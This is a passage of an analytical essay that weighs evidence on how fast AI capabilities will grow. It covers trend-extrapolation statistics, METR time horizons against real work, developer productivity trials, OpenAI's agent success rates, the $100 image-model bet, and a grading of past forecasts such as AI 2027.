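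The cost of a transistor also fell quickly, by about 39% a year on average over the 38 years in Farmer and Lafond's data. But chips' clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s while transistor counts kept rising. As with solar power, whether the trend continued depends on the measure.

Epidemics differ from the other cases because forecasters have a good model of what ends them. Alexander writes that cases grow exponentially until most people are infected and stop once everyone has been. The standard model, which William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927, predicts an earlier turn and a lower ceiling. If each early case infects R others, the number of people infected at one time peaks when the share still susceptible falls to 1/R. The share of the population that eventually catches the disease, z, satisfies:

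z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

If each person with a disease initially infects two others (R = 2), infections peak when half the population is still susceptible, and about 80% eventually catch the disease. If R is 1.5, about 58% do. Forecasters can estimate R early, but their predictions fail if people change their behaviour. Nobody has a comparable equation for predicting AI capabilities.

### Evidence from many technologies

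Studying many technologies at once leaves less room for picking convenient cases. For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues gathered data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, from beer to computer memory, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six forecasting rules by hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the data before some date and checking its predictions against later data.

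The main contest was between two rules. Moore's law, in its general form, is that cost falls exponentially with time. Wright's law is that cost falls as a power of cumulative production, so each doubling of production cuts the cost by the same percentage. Wright's law predicted slightly better, but the difference was small because production usually grew exponentially too:

cost ∝ e^(−at) and production ∝ e^(gt), so cost ∝ production^(−a/g)

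Suppose costs fall by 10% a year while cumulative production grows by 30%. The exponent in Wright's law, a/g, is then 0.40, so each doubling of production cuts the cost by 24%. As long as both trends hold, Moore's law and Wright's law make the same prediction. If production growth drops to 10% a year, Moore's law still predicts a 10% annual fall in cost, while Wright's law predicts just under 4%. Nagy and colleagues had few cases of falling production that could help distinguish the two laws. AI capability has likewise grown with both time and compute, so the past trend alone can't show what would happen if compute growth slowed.

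Combining forecasting rules doesn't offer much protection against error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the rules usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Adding variables to a rule can make forecasts worse. Nagy and colleagues dropped a rule that combined time and production because it fitted past data well but predicted badly.

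### How errors grow with the forecast

Farmer and Lafond estimated how far off a trend forecast is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a good year lowers the whole expected path instead of being followed by a return to the old line. The forecast starts from the latest value and adds the average past change for each year ahead. For a forecast τ years ahead from m years of data, the variance of its error is:

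variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term, τ, reflects the accumulation of future shocks. The second, τ²/m, reflects the error in estimating the drift from a short record, which matters more the further ahead one forecasts. With six years of data, the bracket is 2.67 at two years and 12 at six years. Its square root rises from 1.63 to 3.46, so the standard error roughly doubles. The two terms are equal when τ equals m, and at longer horizons the error in the drift contributes more than future shocks.

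Suppose a model's time horizon grows at a steady average rate, with yearly shocks of one doubling. The table shows the factor by which the forecast would be too high or too low at one standard error.

| Years ahead | Six years of data | Two years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 times | 2.3 times |
| 2 | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| 3 | 4.4 times | 6.7 times |
| 6 | 11 times | 30 times |

A shock of one doubling may be too small. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The fastest was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months. Extending their fitted relation to a horizon that doubles every four months gives shocks of more than two doublings a year, but this extrapolates well beyond their data and applies a relation fitted to costs to a different measure.

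The table also assumes that K is known. Estimating K from six yearly changes raises the expected squared error, relative to the estimated variance, by two-thirds. The correction formula doesn't work with three or fewer changes, so a trend that began in 2024 is too short for estimating its margin of error this way.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method with more than 6,000 forecasts, each based on five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to cluster. When the formula allowed for this clustering, it closely matched the errors. For forecasts beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that real progress was slower than predicted.

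Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved with longer records, up to the 16 yearly changes they used in their main comparison. That is a reason to prefer METR's trend since 2019 to its much steeper trend since 2024. It isn't decisive, because Epoch AI found a real change of pace in 2024 when it tested on held-out data. Farmer and Lafond's data also contain such breaks, but they weren't frequent or large enough to make forecasting useless.

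### Lindy's Law and the start date

Lindy's Law, the default that Alexander recommends, assumes that nobody has reason to think the present is a special moment in a trend's life, so today is equally likely to fall at any point between the trend's start and end. A trend that is t years old will end within s years only if it has already completed more than t/(t + s) of its life, and the chance of that is s/(t + s). A seven-year-old trend therefore has a 2/9 chance of ending within two years, which is Alexander's 22%.

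The table gives the chances for four possible start dates, as of 2026.

| Start of the trend | Age in years | Ends within two years | Ends within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, modern deep learning | 14 | 13% | 26% |
| 2017, the transformer | 9 | 18% | 36% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 | 22% | 42% |
| 2024, reasoning models | 2 | 50% | 71% |

Alexander admits that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary, and his own rule of counting from the last change in the trend favours 2024.

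He writes that a process will "on average" continue about as long as it already has. Under the formula, the median remaining life equals the trend's age, but the average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. His wording better fits a related distribution, in which the average remaining life equals the trend's age. That distribution squares the probability of lasting any given time, so the chance of lasting two more years is (7/9)², or 60%, and the chance of ending sooner rises from 22% to 40%.

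Forecasts for airspeed also depend on the start date. In 1965, a forecaster counting from the first official record in 1906 would have put the chance of the trend ending within 11 years at 16%, while one counting from the jump of 1956 would have put it at 55%. The rule also makes no sense for something with a known lifespan, since it gives a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180.

### Who picks the cases

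People can easily pick cases that fit their conclusion. Alexander's examples of forecasting errors are all cases where forecasters predicted a levelling-off too early. A sceptic could cite airspeed, or nails, whose cost fell for a long time but has risen slightly since the mid-twentieth century. The sceptic could also cite nuclear power, since Farmer and Lafond report that for decades experts' forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three.

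Statistical collections of technologies reduce selection bias but don't remove it. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and excluded 13, including nuclear electricity, because their improvement was not statistically significant. They judged this from each technology's full record, including years that a forecaster partway through it could not have seen. Their test therefore shows how well trends predict technologies that improved overall, but a forecaster must also consider that a technology may belong to the excluded fifth. Even the original 66 included only technologies for which someone had collected data.

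The choice of cases matters a great deal. Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules. Their evidence concerns the cost of a fixed unit, and the closest AI equivalent is the price of a given level of performance. METR's time horizons and top benchmark scores instead track the best performance anyone has achieved, as airspeed records do. Such records need someone to pay for the extreme case. The comparison with the SR-71 is limited, though, because the Air Force had just 32 of them, while AI companies sell their leading models to a large market.

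Alexander replies to sceptics that a forecaster without a causal model still needs a default. He argues that someone who says AI won't reach a given level should either present a model of chips, data and research or explain why Lindy's Law doesn't apply. That is a fair demand, since the fact that every exponential ends doesn't show when this one will. Lindy's Law gives the trend an even chance of lasting another seven years, to 2033, if it began in 2019, but only a 22% chance if it began in 2024. Enthusiasts who are more confident than that also need a causal model.

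## From test scores to finished work

Even if METR's trend lasts for years, it predicts performance on tests, while employers pay for finished work. A test score can rise faster than usefulness because tests leave out parts of a job, such as working out what a client wants or maintaining the program afterwards. Those parts can delay the rest of the job.

### What tests leave out

Understanding AI points out that METR's benchmark, like most AI benchmarks, uses tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and people, and sometimes nobody has decided what needs doing. METR itself listed five ways its tasks differ from real ones: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake is rarely fatal, and little changes unless the model changes it. Witkin concludes in *Against the METR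 graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

That goes too far. In its original paper, METR rated tasks for such "messiness" and found that models did worse on the messier ones but improved on them about as fast as on the others. This suggests that messiness lowers performance more than it slows improvement. But a program scored even the messiest tasks, so the comparison doesn't cover work that only a person can judge.

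Training can widen the gap because developers train models heavily on tasks that a program can score. METR noted in January that it would need more realistic tasks than the developers' own to avoid overestimating real performance. Test designers also tend to choose tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two, which could favour skills that are about to improve.

Epoch AI asked why people still write their own emails if models can do hour-long tasks. Most emails take less than an hour to write, but an email to a client may depend on knowledge of that client built up over months. The time horizon measures the time spent on the task and excludes the time spent acquiring that knowledge.

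In March 2026 METR studied code review, which automatic tests also leave out. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that models had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. They would have accepted only about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. METR allowed for inconsistent reviewing, since the maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had merged. The models couldn't respond to criticism, as a human contributor would, so the study measures how often a first draft is good enough. A programmer who reviewed METR's original paper on the blog emptysqua.re expects models to complete half of month-long tasks within five years where a reliable automatic check exists, but notes that real software work often has no such check.

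### Trials with programmers

A randomised trial measures usefulness more directly. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. At those rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but developers would think it had taken 1 hour 36 minutes.

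The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI's effect, because the models are old and the developers knew their large, mature projects so well that they had unusually little to gain. It is still useful for its finding that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which is a reason for caution with any productivity survey.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new participants took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models probably speed developers up materially, and by more than the raw data show. Some developers had declined to take part or withheld tasks because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk working without it.

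Suppose AI halves the time spent on half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest, so that the average saving is 25%. If developers withhold from the trial half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be only about 17%.

Agents that work in parallel cause a different problem. A developer who would need two hours for one task might supervise four agents and finish four tasks in three hours. Each task takes 50% longer from start to finish, but the developer completes nearly three times as many per hour. METR therefore considers this trial design unreliable for current tools and is looking for others, such as analysing records of agents' work.

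### More code and more pictures

A coding benchmark that ends when the tests pass does not measure how the new code affects later work on the project. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (Hao He and colleagues, 2025) compared about 800 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. The adopters added several times as much code in the first month, but most of the gain disappeared within about two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 40%, and both stayed high. The study links these increases to the later slowdown. The tools date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the effect may have changed.

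Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a larger gap between activity and output in 2026. According to MIT Sloan's account of their study, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

A simple formula shows how such a gap can arise. If coding takes a share s of the time needed for a release, and AI makes coding k times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

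An increase of 180% corresponds to a k of 2.8. If coding takes 36% of the time and nothing else changes, the overall speed-up is 1.3, which matches the rise in releases. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. The 36% is chosen to fit the result, and more activity doesn't necessarily mean faster coding, so the calculation only shows that the two findings are compatible. Further gains in coding speed would raise releases less and less unless models also took over planning, review and testing.

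The missing downloads need another explanation. The additional releases may have had little value, or users may have had no need for more software. In the second case, better models would not increase downloads much either.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Harang Ju and Sinan Aral randomly assigned 2,310 people to work with either another person or an AI agent, and the teams produced 11,138 advertisements for a think tank. People working with AI produced about 60% more per worker and wrote better text, but the all-human teams produced better images. In a field test with about five million impressions, advertisements from the two kinds of team performed similarly overall.

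The experiment shows why ratings of single pictures predict an advertisement's success poorly. Visitors to Arena judge only whether a picture suits a prompt, but an advertisement also needs the right message and has to persuade someone to click. The experiment predates GPT-4o's image generator, so it can't show how well current image models would do.

### OpenAI's record of delegated work

OpenAI has data on a much larger range of real tasks, because its researchers use agents every day. It published two reports under the main title *Research acceleration* (2026), the first in September and the second on 18 November. In the November report, agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

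The rates vary widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two that the Russian site iXBT relays in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
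| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

These differences don't divide neatly between work that a program can check and work that needs judgment. Code for running models is testable, yet agents fail at it three times out of four. Across broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and only 43% for building research infrastructure. Code for a large internal system has to work with the rest of that system, which may be harder than passing a test. The bar for success may also be lower in communication, where an acceptable summary counts even if a better one was possible.

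Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain part of the rise. For example, if agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks on code for running models, increasing monitoring from 20% to 60% of the delegated work raises the overall success rate from 36% to 57%, even though the agents haven't improved. According to the September report, researchers were delegating more higher-level and longer tasks, which would instead hide some of the improvement if the newer tasks were harder than earlier ones of the same estimated length.

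The method adds uncertainty. In September, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded and to estimate how long it would have taken a person. It excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 30 tasks out of 100 succeed, 30 fail and 40 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Human help also matters, because in the six months before the September report, researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

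### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses these data to argue that benchmark horizons are badly misleading about real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons implied by the models' ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, or about nine hours and six hours respectively. He also argues that the gap is growing. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* cites Naam's chart against a critic who had extrapolated METR's horizons and the ECI to predict very powerful AI soon.

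Naam estimates the long horizons in this comparison by converting ECI scores at five points per doubling, so a ten-point error would change an estimate by a factor of four. The highest 80% horizon he reads from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times his estimate for OpenAI and 27 times his estimate for Google, although the companies' newer models should have longer benchmark horizons than Mythos Preview.

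Part of the gap comes from how people estimate the length of a task. METR times skilled contractors who are new to a project, while an expert who knows it might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates describe their own researchers, this familiarity could account for a tenfold difference even if the models perform equally well. That would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold. But the September report does not specify whether its estimates refer to an OpenAI researcher or a newcomer, so we can't assume the tenfold correction applies.

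Random errors in the estimates also lower the 80% horizon, because some long, difficult tasks end up among the short ones and reduce the success rate there. Impossible or ambiguous requests lower it too. If 10% of tasks are impossible, a model must complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if 20% are impossible, it must complete all of the rest. Naam adjusted OpenAI's success rates upward to allow for such requests and for faults in the agents' tools, and he says the uncertainty does not change his overall conclusions much.

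It is harder to establish whether the gap is growing. Google published data for only one period, so its results give no growth rate. OpenAI's November success rates allow a rough check. The table applies METR's success curve to the two task lengths, treating them as 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
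|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The calculation uses only two points for each month, and the 80% horizons extend the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the data. Its October result matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by chance, since he adjusted the success rates first. Even so, it shows why people can disagree about the same data. The 50% horizon grew only somewhat more slowly than METR's 3.6-month doubling time would imply, but the 80% horizon barely grew.

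The difference arises because agents improved more on longer tasks. The odds of success rose 2.9-fold on tasks of two to four hours and 3.6-fold on those of four to eight hours, which flattened the fitted curve. A flatter curve can lower the 80% horizon even when models improve. METR acknowledges this weakness in its own horizons, which also grew slowly at 80% for part of 2025 before rising sharply. Seven months of slow growth at OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that real work will keep falling further behind.

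A constant gap would delay the forecast by a fixed amount. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. If a factor of ten comes from how well OpenAI's researchers know their projects, the remaining delay is about seven months. If the gap keeps growing, adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecast.

Horizons often differ greatly in length even between tests. METR found that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, mainly because models perceived the screen poorly. That gap is at least as large as Naam's, but the computer-use horizons had been growing at a broadly similar pace to the software ones. Naam has good grounds to argue that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job an employer can hand over. His claim about growth needs support from a longer series of measurements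 with a fixed mix of tasks.

### What partial success is worth

A 16-minute horizon at 80% does not mean that agents are useless for longer work. Suppose a task would take a researcher a time T, an agent succeeds with probability p, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes a time r. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task. The expected time is then:

r + (1 − p)T

Delegation saves time if r is less than pT. For a three-hour task with a 46% chance of success, the researcher can spend up to 83 minutes on instructions and checking and still save time on average. This assumes the researcher notices every failure. TechRadar reports that work which appears complete can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct, and an unnoticed mistake may do more harm than the completed task does good. METR puts the required success rate at 98% or more for some tasks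 where reliability is critical and checking is difficult.

OpenAI's researchers value their agents. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of compute a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. In a poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. In another survey, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The respondents work for the company that makes the agents, and METR's first trial showed how badly users can misjudge the benefit. But a preference this lopsided does not fit well with the idea that agents help only with 15-minute tasks.

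OpenAI's use of agents has grown sharply, but its models have not yet begun improving at a comparably faster rate. Between May and October, the agents' working time per researcher grew 11-fold. OpenAI's internal capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch AI's measurements since late 2024. The two measures use different benchmarks, and research done in October may take months to affect a finished model. Even so, use of agents can grow far faster than the results of the research they support.

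People also still supply most of the important ideas. Pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. OpenAI's task success rates measure how well agents carry out assignments, so they don't cover the choice of what to assign.

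### More realistic tests

Kinniment and colleagues tried to cover some of that missing judgment in METR's November tests, in which models did poorly at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the result.

Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify. Each result takes a qualified person's time, and the scale is crude. Verdicts such as "borderline above the bar" can show improvement, but they can't be used to calculate a doubling time because they have no unit. Epoch's trial of models on its own work has the same limitation, because the pass rate stays at zero until a model meets the standard, however much the models improve.

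## Bets and forecasts that have come due

Between 2022 and 2025, many people wrote down predictions about image and code models, and a few bet money on them. Enough of the deadlines have passed to check how accurate their extrapolations were.

### The $100 image bet

In June 2022, soon after OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, Scott Alexander wrote that he expected a few months of research to fix its trouble with compositionality, because a slightly better language model would solve most of it. A reader called Vitor thought this was naive. He argued that DALL-E 2 failed because it had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem would be about as hard as building general AI. They bet $100 on it.

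Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* sets out the terms. On 1 June 2025, the bettors would give five prompts to the image model Alexander chose as the best available and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each produced at least one image that was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disagreements. Robots could replace people in the images because some models at the time refused to draw humans.

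DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts. The table shows how later models did and who judged them. For DALL-E 3, it gives the number of acceptable images out of ten.

| Prompt | Imagen, Sept. 2022 (Alexander) | Imagen, Sept. 2022 (Surge AI) | DALL-E 3, Jan. 2024 (Surge AI) | Imagen 3, Dec. 2024 (Alexander) | GPT-4o, June 2025 (Alexander, Gwern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder, key in its mouth | No | No | 0 | No | Yes |
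| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Yes | Yes | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: child riding a llama through a desert, bell on its tail | Yes | Split | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick | No | No | 0 | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | Yes | No | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts passed | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

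Alexander first claimed to have won his bet in September 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* reports that Google's Imagen passed three prompts and another Google model, Parti, passed two. Readers protested, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate models, asked ten raters to judge the pictures. The raters split evenly over whether a globe on the llama's rear was a bell on its tail. None thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer or stood inside a cathedral. Alexander withdrew his claim.

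In January 2024 Surge AI tested two newer models with five raters. DALL-E 3 passed two prompts, and Midjourney failed all 50 of its images. Prediction market users had put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62%, and some were furious with the verdict.

The rule of one good image in ten was generous, since a model that gets a prompt right only 7% of the time has an even chance of passing. DALL-E 3 passed the farmer prompt with two acceptable images of ten, and at that success rate a second batch of ten would have had an 11% chance of failing. A pass could therefore mean that a model drew the scene reliably or that it succeeded once by chance. A close verdict could also depend on whether one rater considered a color red.

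An informal test of Imagen 3 in December 2024 used four images per prompt instead of ten. The tester counted four passes, but Alexander counted three because he saw no lipstick on the fox. Three would have been enough to win, but Surge AI's judge didn't answer Alexander's message, so he waited for the deadline. GPT-4o then passed all five prompts at the first attempt. A model with a 50% chance of passing each prompt would do that about 3% of the time. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, although he attributed the basketball's doubtful colour to the picture's yellow tint.

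### What the bet could test

Alexander made the bet with a pattern in mind, that newer models could often answer questions older ones had failed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the field, had published lists of questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander describes giving the same questions to a newer version of GPT-3. By his count, it got between five and seven right out of nine that GPT-2 had failed, and four and a half out of six that the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried his own questions similar to those on the GPT-2 list, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's. He concluded that each flaw Marcus found would probably last a year or two, but he allowed that Marcus could still be right about a deeper limit.

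When Alexander announced his win, Marcus conceded the bet in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* but denied that image models had mastered compositionality. He argued that developers can fix any known prompt by adding training data, so success on five prompts that had been public for three years shows little about others. He found half a dozen new failures in less than an hour. In one, GPT-4o failed four times in a row to draw five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels.

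Training on the published prompts may have helped, but it can't explain the whole improvement. Marcus himself found that GPT-4o could draw a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which was not one of the five prompts. Davis's reruns and GenEval 2 also showed large gains on other prompts. Marcus's point about range is stronger. GPT-4o still failed Alexander's own harder prompt, which combined the fox, the lipstick, the basketball, the raven and the key with a newspaper headline. The bet established that a model could handle scenes with a few unusual relations by mid-2025, but not how far that ability extended.

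The bet also could not show what caused the improvement. Alexander had guessed that DALL-E 3 would be much larger than DALL-E 2 but otherwise basically the same, and that it would solve all these problems. DALL-E 3 passed only two prompts, even with better captions and rewritten requests, and GPT-4o, the model that won the bet, generated its pictures in a different way. The result supports his extrapolation of the trend more than his theory that size was enough. He was also wrong about the "few months", since the win took two and a half years even by his own count. Vitor lost on the date, but the bet doesn't refute his view that the task requires an internal model of the world, because GPT-4o may have something like one.

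Marcus forecast in return that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. This rule favours the critic as much as the ten-image rule favoured the model. If a model fails on 3% of strange prompts, someone who tries 100 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Marcus could therefore be right even if models draw nearly everything that ordinary users request. For a fair bet, he and an opponent would need to agree in advance on how to pick new prompts and what failure rate counts as "easy to find".

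### Forecasts about code and deep learning

Three months before the image bet, Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that making neural networks larger would not give them real comprehension or reliability, and he recommended combining them with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and variables. As a forecast that test results would stall, the essay was badly wrong. GPT-4 appeared a year later, and time horizons then grew from minutes to hours. But Marcus gave no score or deadline, so nobody can say exactly when the forecast failed. The essay's defenders can also point out that coding agents, which pair a neural network with ordinary programs that run tests, look a little like the hybrid he recommended.

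In March 2025, Dario Amodei made his best-known forecast, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. HNGN's *Anthropic CEO warns AI could make software engineers obsolete within 12 months* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of 2025 and concludes that the forecast came true at Anthropic but not elsewhere, where estimates ranged from 25% to 40%.

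It is unclear whether the forecast came true even at Anthropic. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, put the AI-generated share of the company's code at "pretty much 100%". But Amodei's figure for May was about 80% of merged code, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude Is Writing 80% of Its Own Code*. Presumably the two men were counting different things. By merged code, Anthropic was still below 90% eight months after the original deadline. Amodei was right that the share would rise very fast, but his forecast was too early for his own company and much too early for the industry.

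At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's CEO made a follow-up forecast that comes due in January 2027. Sengupta's *Anthropic CEO's chilling prediction* quotes him as saying "I think… I don't know… we might be six to twelve months away" from a model that does "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do. In HNGN's headline, this became a warning that engineers could be obsolete within 12 months. Anyone grading the forecast will have to choose between "most" and "all" and decide how much to allow for his hedging.

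### Forecasting panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that asked precise questions of AI experts and superforecasters, among others. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record on general political and economic questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions that have since resolved. Language models did much better than either group had expected on the benchmarks MATH (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The superforecasters underestimated progress more than the experts did.

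A survey that forecast AI progress in 2025 came closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median forecasts with the best results at the end of the year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, respondents expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. They were furthest off on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%.

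On SWE-bench Verified they erred the other way, expecting 88% when the best score was 81%. The benchmark's faulty tests may have limited legitimate scores to about 84%, so the miss doesn't necessarily mean that coding ability grew more slowly than they thought.

The institute's current panel, LEAP, began forecasting in 2025. Todd, a member, graded the panel's forecasts and his own in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Most of the panel expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of contest programming problems, Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public. The best model scored 53% by the end of 2025.

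Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points. A score that rose from 5% to 10% in a year would reach 25% after three more years if it kept gaining 5 points a year, but about 51% if its odds kept growing by the same factor.

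These misses are correlated, because a forecaster who wrongly expected the faster trend to end would guess too low on mathematics, coding contests and time horizons at once. Ten underestimates that share a cause are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. A panel that has recently been too cautious several times could still overestimate progress next time if the trend slows.

A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers may contain the largest forecasting error. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, but mathematicians may need years to check the proof, so the forecast isn't settled yet.

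Some forecasts of distant events have moved later. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from around 2031 to around 2033 during 2025. The question requires a system with robotic as well as intellectual skills, so rapid progress in code needn't bring the date closer. The revision shows only that forecasters came to think their earlier date was too early, and they may have been right the first time.

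### AI 2027, graded by its authors

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes AI companies automating their own coding and then their research, and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Scott Alexander. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, but his median was already 2028 and other members' medians were later still. Alexander suggested treating it as a scenario at about the 80th percentile for speed, so grading it as a median forecast would test a claim that its authors didn't make.

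The AI 2027 scenario included many numerical predictions that could be checked. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on these had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75%. The scenario places its 2027 events 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, so at the 65% pace those events would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

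The overall figure of 65% combines quite different results. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the scenario's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. The overall figure also depends on the method of combining results. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, according to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, but seven of the 15 predictions are about compute, so it weighs heavily in that average.

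An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, had been more favourable. In the autumn of 2025 it judged that events were only about a month behind the scenario, and noted that the early predictions were the easiest to verify. The blog Second Thoughts was more critical. It pointed out that the measure that matters most to the scenario is how much AI speeds up AI research, and that the authors' own estimate of this was only 17% of the predicted level, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction pulled up the average. One of the authors replied that companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. For example, Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

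### The revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times. Its December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier models had, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's August update made the dates only slightly earlier.

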